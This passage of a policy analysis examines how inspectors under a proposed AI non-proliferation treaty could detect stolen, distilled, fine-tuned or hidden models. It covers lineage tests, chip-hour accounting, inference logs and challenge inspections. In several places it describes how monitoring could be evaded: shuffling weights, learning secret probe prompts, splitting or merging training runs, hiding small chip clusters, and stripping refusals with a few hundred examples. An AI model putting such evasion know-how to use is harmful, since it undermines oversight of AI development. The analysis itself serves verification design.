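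| Shadow models | The distiller's questions, access to the teacher and suspect, 100 comparison models | All | About 2% |

Distillers will probably rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them. Chen and Du tried this, and their test still flagged every suspect model, though the scores moved closer to those of models not trained on the teacher's answers. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify the original teacher or the model that rewrote the answers. None of the three studies tested a student model whose teacher only graded its outputs.

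Even a small error rate matters when inspectors test many models. If they tested 500 models from innocent developers with a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would make about ten false accusations.

### AI text on the open web

A model can also pick up a teacher model's traits without its developer querying the teacher. People post AI answers on forums, in code repositories and on their own websites, and developers collect training text from all of these. Researchers also publish datasets of a model's reasoning that anyone can download.

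Rawat and colleagues may have found a case of models learning from the outputs of OpenAI's o1 through the web. o1 uses unusual Unicode characters more often than other models, and "student" models trained on its answers become better at predicting those characters. The team tested for this in four students it had distilled from o1 and nine models it did not expect to be o1's students. All four students tested positive, as did three of the other nine, all from Google's Gemma 3 family. The highest Gemma 3 score was 0.037, and the lowest score among the four students was 0.057. Gemma 2, which Google released before o1 existed, tested negative. This pattern fits contamination from o1 outputs on the web, but it doesn't rule out a difference in how Google trained the two generations.

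Suppliers could reduce the problem by marking only the answers they send to suspicious accounts. Text that ordinary customers post online would then carry no fingerprint, so it would be much harder for a developer to claim that a strong fingerprint in its student model came from public text. A distiller could still post its collected answers on a public site and claim to have found them there, but the upload would also leave evidence.

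An output test should therefore start an investigation, not decide it. The training data are much better evidence. An AI agreement could require developers in forgoing states to keep the data from every training run above a modest size, with a record of where each part came from, and to show them to inspectors after a positive test. The data would help inspectors distinguish an apparent accident, such as a few thousand stray chatbot answers among billions of web pages, from apparent distillation, such as a folder with 13 million coding sessions from one model. A dishonest developer could delete the folder, but it would then have to explain why its records had a gap where the test found evidence of a teacher model.

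## Fine-tuning models that have been released

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download a copy. The NPT divides states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, but publishing a model removes that division for that model. Read literally, Article II would put a state that had agreed to forgo such models in breach as soon as one of its ministries downloaded a prohibited one, just as it would with a leaked model. The breach would mean little, because every other state could download the same file on the same day.

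A state that downloads a released model and trains it further has arguably manufactured a model, but only if the result counts as a different model. The words "otherwise acquire" don't settle whether it does. Drafters would have to choose whether to ban releasing weights, having them, or training them further, and to say how much further training makes a new model.

### How far behind a download leaves a state

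The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and seven points.

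The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber tests in October, was six to seven months behind. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months. Averages may also overstate how capable open models are, because developers can train towards well-known public tests. Still, as long as developers keep releasing models, a state that waits half a year can download roughly what the leading companies have now.

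It can then train the model further. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 80% of the AIME 2024 maths problems, compared with 39% for the ordinary V3. It wrote in *Nature* that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of what V3 took. Scher and colleagues use estimates of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, which imply that the extra training took about five times as much. Since outside estimates can differ this widely even for a famous model, inspectors would struggle to estimate how much computation went into fine-tuning a secret one.

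Other open models have improved in smaller steps:

| Earlier model | Later model | Months between releases | Change in Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 142.2 to 146.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | GLM-4.7 | 3 | 141.4 to 144.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 145.6 to 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | 2 | 146.6 to 149.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 148.2 to 151.6 |

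If these pairs share a base model, as most of the version numbers suggest, a few months of further training added about three or four points, nearly half the gap between open and closed models. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty ranges overlap in every pair and developers rarely publish a model that scores worse than the last one.

The original developers also did this work with their own data, so outsiders may gain less. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3.

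Removing a model's refusals is much easier than adding skills, and a few hundred training examples can be enough. Fine-tuning a model of R1's size on that many examples takes less than 10^17 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. A compute limit that allowed ordinary fine-tuning therefore could not prevent people from removing refusals.

### Banning release, possession or further training

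A ban on release would be the easiest to enforce, because few developers can make such models and nobody can publish one secretly. If states are unsure how dangerous the next models will be, they have good reason to ban release early, because they could lift the ban later but a developer can't recall a published model.

A ban on release would have drawbacks. Hospitals and ministries often run open models on their own machines because their data must stay on site. Countries without AI companies would depend on foreign suppliers that could cut them off. Researchers, including those who develop the lineage tests described below, would lose access to new weights. Governments may also disagree about the principle, since China's proposed export rules would license a first release almost automatically. The ban would not affect models that are already public.

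A ban on possession would cover models that have already been released, but states couldn't enforce it against individuals without searching their drives. Governments that complied would delete their copies while others kept theirs. If the parties later lifted the ban, those that had complied could download the models again, provided someone had saved them.

A narrower version could work, in which inspectors at declared data centres check that nobody is running a listed model there. This would matter if a released model turned out to be dangerous just to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a model that could cause a catastrophe when used would need controls on its use as well as its training, and that controls on use would be more invasive.

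The MIRI draft instead limits further training. People can keep using released models, and a hospital can adapt one to its own records, since that takes little computation. Inspectors can enforce this limit the same way as the limit on new models, by monitoring chips. But everyone would still have access to whatever the released models can already do. A breach is also hard to undo, because a state ordered to delete an illegally trained version could keep a copy.

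It seems most sensible to ban the release of new models above the treaty's limit and to restrict further training of those already released. The treaty should also ban possession, but only of versions trained in breach of it. Without this ban, a state could download an illegal version made abroad without exceeding any training limit itself.

### When an altered model becomes a new one

The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. The European Union instead uses a share of the original model's training compute. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of that compute. The guidelines behind this rule are not legally binding, and the Commission says it will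 still assess each case.

The Commission first considered a fixed line. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, an earlier draft put it at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the MIRI limit. The final rule is much looser for large models:

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One third | Multiple of the MIRI limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, smallest version | 8 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3 |
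| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 19 |
| A model at 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 330 |

The two rules agree for an original model of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. (The row for Llama 2 only illustrates the arithmetic, because the model is slightly below the size at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.)

For DeepSeek-R1, the European rule would allow more further training than the MIRI draft allows for an entirely new model. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so the MIRI limit on further training works out to about 450 billion tokens, and the European threshold to about six trillion. The cluster of 757 H100s, just below the American licensing threshold for rented chips, would reach the MIRI limit in four days and the European threshold in 52.

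If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took to train, it should use a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose "systemic risk" and one third of 10^23 for others, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so a treaty that set its threshold as a share of the original model's compute would need a similar fallback.

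The European rule suits its purpose, which is to decide who has to document a model. A company that changes a model slightly shouldn't have to document all of it, and even a company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes. In a ban, a threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute would perversely allow the most further training on the models that took the most compute.

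The share also applies only to other people's models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under the guidelines, further training by the original provider never creates a new model. Moonshot said that it made Kimi K2.5 by training the base version of K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, nearly as many as K2 was first trained on. Another developer who did that would become the provider of a new model, but K2.5 apparently counts as the same model as K2 because Moonshot trained both. A treaty with this exception would let any developer keep improving its old models indefinitely.

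A fixed limit is therefore better for a treaty, but 10^23 FLOP may be too high to prevent large improvements. By DeepSeek's figures, the training that turned V3 into R1 took only about twice that much, and methods have improved since. Drafters would also have to specify which computation counts toward the limit. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes to generating attempts at tasks, before the weights are adjusted. If the treaty didn't count that computation, a developer could do far more training than the limit suggests.

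### Small steps and merged models

The MIRI draft's limits apply to each training run, so a state might try to divide a large run into smaller ones. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total nine times the post-training limit, but each would need approval, so inspectors could notice the pattern. Runs of less than 10^22 FLOP need no approval. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could do 11 of these in about 80 days, which together would exceed the post-training limit. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters by learning or search. The whole series might count as one run under that definition, but a government could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

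The European share has the same weakness. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), includes the maths model Llemma, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens. That is 37.5% of Llama 2's original training tokens, or over a third. But Meta did most of this training when it turned Llama 2 into a programming model, and outside researchers added only the last 200 billion tokens. Neither step alone would make a new model under the European rule. Under the MIRI draft, even the total, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for the smallest version, would be legal with approval.

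Merging models makes it harder to count training computation. Suppose ten laboratories each train a copy of R1 with 9 × 10^22 FLOP on a different subject, then average the ten sets of weights. The averaging takes almost no computation and probably isn't a training run under the draft, because nothing is learned. No laboratory would have exceeded the limit, but the merged model would have some of the benefit of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less what is usually lost in merging.

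The treaty could deal with both problems by keeping a running total for each model:

added compute = sum of all the different training runs behind the model since the original release

Suppose one laboratory trains R1 with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and publishes the result. Two other laboratories each train the published version with another 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and someone merges the two resulting models. The total is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, counting the shared first run once, so the merged model is over the limit.

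This rule depends on records that people who download a modified model from a stranger won't have. It could reasonably require records only from those who train or run models on declared clusters, and let them use a model of unknown history only after inspectors have tested it.

### Comparing the weights

If a state says it trained a model from scratch, inspectors can test whether the model descends from a released one, most directly by comparing the weights.

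Inside a model are layers of hidden units, each with its own set of weights. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units and all their connections changes the file but not the model's answers. Two models that started from different random weights will have unrelated orders, whereas fine-tuning normally leaves each unit in its place. Zhu and colleagues use this as follows:

1. They take the same layer from both models.
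2. They pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the paired weights are as similar as possible overall.
3. They check whether the paired units are in the same positions.

A rank correlation measures the agreement:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h(h² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units, and *d* is the difference between the positions of two paired units. *r* is 1 if every unit is in its original place, and should be close to zero if the models are unrelated. Each layer of the smallest Llama 2 model has 11,008 units. With that many, *r* would typically differ from zero by only about 0.01 by chance, so even a value of 0.1 would be strong evidence of common descent.

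The team tested 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test found all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma. It also confirmed that the Mistral model leaked in 2024 descends from Llama 2.

The test gives an exact p-value, the probability of such a close match if the models were independent. The calculation only requires that the training method for one of the two models treated all hidden units alike. A holder that knows how it trained its own model can therefore rely on a match without trusting the suspect. The absence of a match doesn't show that the models are independent, because a state could shuffle the hidden units after fine-tuning and defeat the test without changing how its model behaves.

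A second test by the same team lines up the two models' units before comparing them, so shuffling the units doesn't defeat it. It also works on models with different architectures and can identify which parts one model took from another. It gave values near zero for all the related pairs, even when the team had retrained whole layers from scratch. These values aren't exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between zero and one, as true p-values would be.

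*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven lineage tests under more controlled conditions, partly on language models with about 30 million weights. Its own method and an older one perfectly separated related models from unrelated ones, but the language-model part included only 45 pairs of models. Results from models that small are weak evidence about frontier models, which are tens of thousands of times larger.

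All these methods require the suspect model's weights. The MIRI draft would let the treaty body request copies of models from approved training runs, but a state that had secretly trained a model would be very unlikely to offer it for testing.

### Comparing the answers

Behavioural fingerprints require only the ability to query the suspect model. Unlike the fingerprints used against distillation, they don't require the supplier to mark its answers in advance.

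*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searches for about 300 odd-looking prompts that make the original model slightly more likely to output one particular word than another. An unrelated model is unlikely to share all these tendencies, but a fine-tuned copy should keep most of them. The method counts how often a suspect model shows the same tendency as the original and compares the result with a threshold set using unrelated models.

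They tested five original models against 463 versions with further training and 230 compressed ones. Using only text from the suspect models, the method caught 87% to 96% of the further-trained versions, depending on the original, and 81% to 98% of the compressed ones. False matches stayed at or below 1.5%. Most of the versions it missed had become much worse at general tests, which the team takes as a sign that they had drifted far from the original. A version that a state had greatly improved might also have drifted far, and the study doesn't show whether the method would catch it.

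*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model was derived from an original model by looking for shared mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 on which the original confidently chooses the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. It then puts the same 40 questions to the suspect.

In a test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-match rate of 1%. It scored a randomly chosen related pair above a randomly chosen unrelated one about 97% of the time. On the same pairs and at the same false-match rate, Hu and colleagues' method detected only 7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of rival methods largely to differences in how questions had to be phrased for different kinds of model. That explanation is plausible, but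 it also shows that error rates depend heavily on who designs the comparison.

Stemma assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it. The model's owner may know how the method works but not which questions the tester will ask. Zhang and colleagues concede that an owner could change its model's behaviour on the public question set they mostly used, and suggest using private questions. Hu and colleagues tested evasion and found that owners who knew the exact prompts could evade detection completely, while those who knew only the general method almost always failed. Inspectors would therefore have to keep their questions secret and replace them after use, since the model's owner could record them.

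A model may have several ancestors, through successive fine-tunings or a merger. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for them in a list of candidates. The procedure tests whether any candidate is suspiciously similar to the model in question, sets the closest one aside, and repeats until none stands out. The experiments used 455 models with up to three billion weights. With two real ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both 96% of the time and selected 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included an unrelated one. It can't find an ancestor that isn't on the list.

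| Test | What the tester needs | Related models or pairs found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first test | Both models' weights, same architecture | 69 of 69 pairs | Set by the tester |
| Hu and colleagues | The original's weights, the suspect's text | 81% to 98% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Stemma | The original's probabilities, the suspect's text | 87.8% | 1% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from the suspect and all candidates | Both ancestors in 96% of cases | About 0.1 models per test |

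The tests also define descent differently. Zhu and colleagues count a model distilled from another model's answers as independent if it started from its own random weights, whereas Stemma's benchmark counts distilled versions as related. A state that distilled a model this way could truthfully say that it had never downloaded the original, and its model could still fail a behavioural test.

Behavioural tests are best used for screening. Zhang and colleagues call their scores statistical evidence, not definitive proof, and advise against relying on them alone. A match would justify demanding the weights, which inspectors could then compare directly.

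### Dating the training and measuring how much there was

Descent from a stolen model is strong evidence of a breach, because only the holder should have the original. If everyone may use a released model, it is no offence to have a model descended from it. Under a treaty that limited further training, inspectors would have to show how much training someone had added and that it happened after the treaty took effect, but none of these tests measures the amount or timing of training.

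The distance between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's is a poor guide to how much computation the training used, although it tends to grow as training goes on. A developer can make larger adjustments at each step, and adding random noise moves the weights without any training. It is nearly as hard to establish when the training took place, because anyone can change the date on a file. The original's release date helps a little, because the owner must have fine-tuned the model after that date unless they had early access.

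A register would help more. When the treaty took effect, each party could list the cryptographic hashes of the modified models it already had. A state could register as many files as it liked, but not a model it hadn't yet trained. If inspectors later found an unregistered descendant of R1 that did much better than R1 on private tests, they could ask for its training records and compare them with the chip records from declared data centres. This comparison wouldn't work for a model trained on an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, because there would be no chip records.

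## Finding an undeclared model when the route is unknown

Suppose a forgoing state has declared one data centre with 1,000 H100s, and its largest reported training run used 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Foreign contractors notice that the tax ministry's software assistant seems as good as a closed model that an American company trained a year earlier with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 15 times as much as the state's largest reported run. The state may have stolen a model, bought one, trained one abroad, distilled one or fine-tuned one. It may also have lawfully trained its own model using better methods. An inspector has to decide whether anything is wrong before knowing what kind of evidence to look for.

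The state can also choose the route that inspectors watch least. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational cheat will do this, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of foreign training runs but only 20% of thefts, a well-informed state would steal a model and face a 20% chance of being caught.

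### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors use a method called material accountancy. They compare the material a plant should have with the material they measure there:

unexplained difference = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 102, eight kilograms are missing, roughly what the IAEA assumes a state needs for one bomb. Measurements are never exact. A plant that handles eight tonnes a year and measures to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, which is one reason the IAEA doesn't rely on arithmetic alone. It also has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

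The method works for plutonium because the same material can't be in a bomb and in the storeroom at once. Weights can be copied, so a holder's closing stock is the same whether or not somebody has taken a copy. A forgoing state's declared stock of zero is no more informative, since the state could acquire a model without anything going missing elsewhere.

Chips are easier to count. Baker and colleagues compare the resources that go into AI and find that data and algorithms take up little space, while electricity has many other uses. High-end chips are both bulky and fairly specialised, so they propose to account for the work chips do. In simplified form:

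unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared training − declared running − idle time

The state's 1,000 H100s provide 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors estimate the chips' use from power meters and other sensors with an error of 5%, about 108,000 chip-hours could go undetected. At 40% of peak speed, those hours would provide 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft allows for post-training. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to hide because it would take about a third of the total chip-hours.

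Even a perfect balance would show only that the chips did the work the state declared. It wouldn't show where the weights came from, and some routes involve no new training at all:

| Route | What the forgoing state's training records show | What training records elsewhere show |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Nothing | Only the holder's original run |
| Purchase | Nothing | Only the seller's original run |
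| Foreign-hosted training | Nothing | A large run in the host state, perhaps under another customer's name |
| Distillation | A small run, possibly below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold | Only the teacher's original run |
| Fine-tuning | A small run, or several | Only the original developer's run |

A state that stole a model, bought one or paid to use a foreign data centre would therefore have the same clean record at home as a state that had only downloaded a released model.

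### Comparing ability with declared compute

Inspectors could instead test what the model can do and judge whether the declared training could have produced it. That judgment depends on how quickly developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, and published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) quotes an estimate of 2.83 times. These figures appear to come from the same 2024 study, so their agreement is weak evidence. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from three to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found a range of two to 400 times, with a median of about ten,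 but it describes its method as quite unreliable.

The table applies some of these rates to the tax ministry's model. It shows how much compute an honest developer would need to match the American model, and whether the declared run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year (FLOP) | Declared run enough? | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Declared run enough? |
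|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 × 10^24 | No | 7.5 × 10^23 | No |
| 3 times | 10^24 | No | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^23 | No | 8 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 10 times | 3 × 10^23 | No | 3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 60 times | 5 × 10^22 | Yes | 8 × 10^20 | Yes |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, the state would have needed five times the compute it declared, but if it falls 60-fold, a quarter would have been enough. The compute an honest developer might need therefore differs 20-fold between the two rates after one year and 400-fold after two. After two years at the faster rate, the state could have trained the model in a run too small to require reporting.

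*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some reason to doubt that the fastest rates apply here. It finds that efficiency gains depend strongly on the size of the training run, and attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. If that is right, a state confined to small runs may gain less from new methods than the largest developers do. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation, so it is a weak basis for accusing a government.

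A treaty body could rely less on published rates if it took its own measurements. Article XIII of the MIRI draft would let it test models from approved training runs. After testing 50 models trained with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, it would know how well such models usually perform and would have reason to ask about one that performed far better.

A genuine discovery would stand out in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Under the MIRI draft, a state that claimed a breakthrough of this size might be admitting to another breach, because the draft restricts research into much more efficient training. An agreement that copied only the NPT's wording would have no such rule, so the state could claim a breakthrough and refuse to explain it by calling the method a trade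 secret.

Released models are another innocent explanation. If states may run them, the test is informative only when it finds abilities beyond those of the best released model. By Epoch AI's figures, a stolen frontier model would stay ahead of released models for about four months on average. The state could also claim it gave an older model better prompts or more computing time. Inspectors can account for this by giving the suspect and comparison models the same prompts and computing budget.

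The test is most useful when the gap is very large. Matching a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train, while staying under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, would require a thousandfold gain in training efficiency. That would take over six years if efficiency tripled each year, and about 20 months if it rose 60-fold each year. If a forgoing state had a model that good after six months, efficiency gains at any of the usual estimated rates would be too slow to explain it.

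### Asking for the training history

If the state admits having the model and claims to have trained it, inspectors can ask for proof. Developers normally save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Inspectors could pick stretches between checkpoints at random, repeat the training with the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. If a run had 1,000 equal stretches, repeating ten would take 1% of the original computation.

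A thief with only the finished weights would have to invent a believable training history for them. Baker and colleagues list detecting fake data and code as an unsolved problem, so a good forgery might pass. But producing one would take work, and the forgers would have to keep it secret.

Inspectors could also interview the people who supposedly trained the model. Article IX of the MIRI draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The article is meant to enforce limits on research, but the interviews would also help here. Engineers who really trained a model can describe the runs that failed and the data they threw out, and their separate accounts should roughly agree.

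### Checking what the chips run

A state that denies having the model won't provide a training history, so inspectors have to look for the model in use. This means monitoring chips when they run models as well as when they train them.

Article VII of the MIRI draft would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in declared data centres, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. If the treaty body couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Most of these measures are meant to catch training. One proposed measure is to connect chips with slow cables, which would hinder training but wouldn't stop a state from running a stolen model, because running a finished model doesn't need such fast connections.

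Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Looking for an undeclared model is somewhat easier than judging every use, because inspectors only have to identify the model. The operator could declare a cryptographic hash of every model it runs and keep a log of requests and answers. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of the requests on the declared model and compare the answers with the log. A model's answers are usually partly random, and chips can round numbers differently, but Baker and colleagues think operators could control both well enough for the answers to match exactly.

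If one in 100 logged answers came from an undeclared model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such answer about 95% of the time. If one in 10,000 did, inspectors would need a sample of 30,000 for the same chance. A careful cheater would keep those answers out of the log, so sampling the log would not find them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check the log. A device at the data centre's external connection would hash and timestamp all traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. This would make it hard to serve a whole ministry from an undeclared model, unless the ministry's staff worked inside the data centre. It wouldn't help with chips that the state had never declared, which the paper leaves out of scope.

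### How many chips a stolen model needs

Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. Suppose a stolen model has a trillion weights and uses 50 billion of them for each token, so each token takes 10^11 operations. An H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed, to allow for the time it spends fetching weights from memory, would produce about 1,000 tokens a second. If each AI agent generates 50 tokens a second, ten thousand agents would need about 500 chips.

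This estimate is rough, and agents that work with very long documents could need several times as many. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could run about 300 agents by the same arithmetic, but probably far fewer in practice because the weights would take up most of its memory.

In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI argues that a country without many chips couldn't run the best existing models at a competitive cost. That matters much less to an intelligence service than to a company selling a chatbot, because the service might be willing to pay ten times the market price for a model it wasn't supposed to have.

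Five hundred chips would be very hard to find from outside. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can find most data centres with about 10,000 H100s, because the large cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state hides its chips, *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't rule out secret sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

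Sales records don't account for every chip either. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. The paper predicts that further work will trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. The state might not even need a secret site, because if it declared 10,000 chips, 500 of them would fall within a 5% measurement error.

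Security features inside the chips could help with small clusters. A chip could be built to start only with approved software, which could record every model it runs. Baker and colleagues consider this one of the few technical approaches that might work for small-scale use, but they expect today's versions to be hackable. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state.

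### Whistleblowers, spies and surprise visits

Somebody in the state knows where the model came from. Article X of the MIRI draft would protect people who report violations, and their families, from dismissal, prosecution and violence. It would also void non-disclosure agreements that prevent reporting, provide anonymous reporting channels, and require parties to offer asylum. The NPT gives informants no such protection from their own governments.

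Baker and colleagues also propose regular meetings between staff and inspectors. An employee could sit at a computer and check the employer's declarations about their own work, while a representative of each side stayed in the room but could not see the screen. The employee could then report an error without finding an inspector in secret. The scheme also makes it harder for staff to claim ignorance, since an engineer who has read that the ministry runs only released models would almost certainly notice an unreleased one.

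Reports like this are more likely when many people are involved. The published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A state that steals a finished model doesn't need that many people. A few hackers and a dozen or so trusted engineers might be enough, and Baker and colleagues doubt that methods based on personnel would work reliably for such small operations. The more the state uses the model, though, the more people see what it can do. Staff at the tax ministry, for example, may well notice that their assistant suddenly got much better, even if they don't know it is stolen.

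Intelligence agencies can search for an undeclared model without the suspect's cooperation. Intelligence from other states helped the IAEA uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. For a stolen model, the best lead might be an intercepted message or a record of the original break-in. The intelligence agency may refuse to reveal how it got this evidence, and the accused state will then call it a fabrication.

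A challenge inspection could test such a claim, though a state would face at most 20 of these a year. Under Article X, the host must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The site's operators could use the 24 hours to erase the weights or, if the weights were encrypted, erase only the key, which would take seconds. It would be much harder for them to get 500 chips, or about 63 servers, past the officials searching vehicles.

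Inspectors are therefore more likely to find the hardware than the model. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster above 16 H100s is itself a breach. If an agreement banned only acquiring models, finding the chips would not prove a breach, and the operator could say they were for something innocent, such as weather forecasting.

A more serious weakness is that the draft's council must agree to an inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself or an ally. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear making a mistaken accusation or being accused in return.

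Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for an explanation first, then investigate the suspicious site or team more closely, and demand that the state switch off its chips only in an extreme case. The MIRI draft would give the state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. Those deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a state could delete a file long before they expire.

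### What inspectors would learn

An innocent state may have good reasons to refuse an examination. Its model could contain commercial secrets, and the logs could contain medical records or classified plans. The company that thinks its model was stolen has a similar problem, because inspectors need its weights for the most direct lineage tests. A leak of either side's weights during the investigation would create another unauthorised copy.

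Both sides could send encrypted files to a computer whose security they had both checked. It would run an agreed test and release only "match" or "no match". This would reveal very little about the files, but a wrongly accused state would have little evidence with which to dispute the result. More detailed results would be easier to challenge, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried confidential testing of this general kind, though not for a treaty dispute between hostile governments.

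Keeping logs for inspectors also gives thieves a new target. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the logs would cost only about 0.01% as much as running the model, but some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests. An agreement could let operators delete logs after a few days, or let large customers store their own. Either choice would make it harder to investigate a suspicion that arose months later.

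The information would also be valuable to the governments doing the checking. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A smaller state might reasonably see this as legalised industrial espionage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that people could misuse verification tools. A system that records what every data centre runs would help a government watch its own citizens.

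The draft tries to limit these drawbacks by giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and relying more on automated checks there. Governments would probably insist on something like this before signing. But a government that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to run it in a military data centre.

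## Which routes a prohibition would have to name

A government that runs a stolen frontier model in a military data centre has plainly "otherwise acquired" it, even if inspectors can't get in to check. The phrase much less clearly covers a government that trained its own model on a foreign chatbot's answers. Drafters could respond with broader wording, a list of prohibited routes, or duties on the companies that have the models.

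### Five wordings compared

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. The word "retain" covers weapons that a state already had when it joined, which the NPT leaves in doubt. The convention doesn't expressly forbid use, but according to IIHL (2021), an Italian institute that teaches the law of war, a conference of members later declared that use would also break the treaty because "use presupposes possession".

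The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans transfer and use expressly. New members have 30 days to declare what they have, as OPCW's *Article I* explains, and must then destroy it. (The OPCW is the body that runs the convention.)

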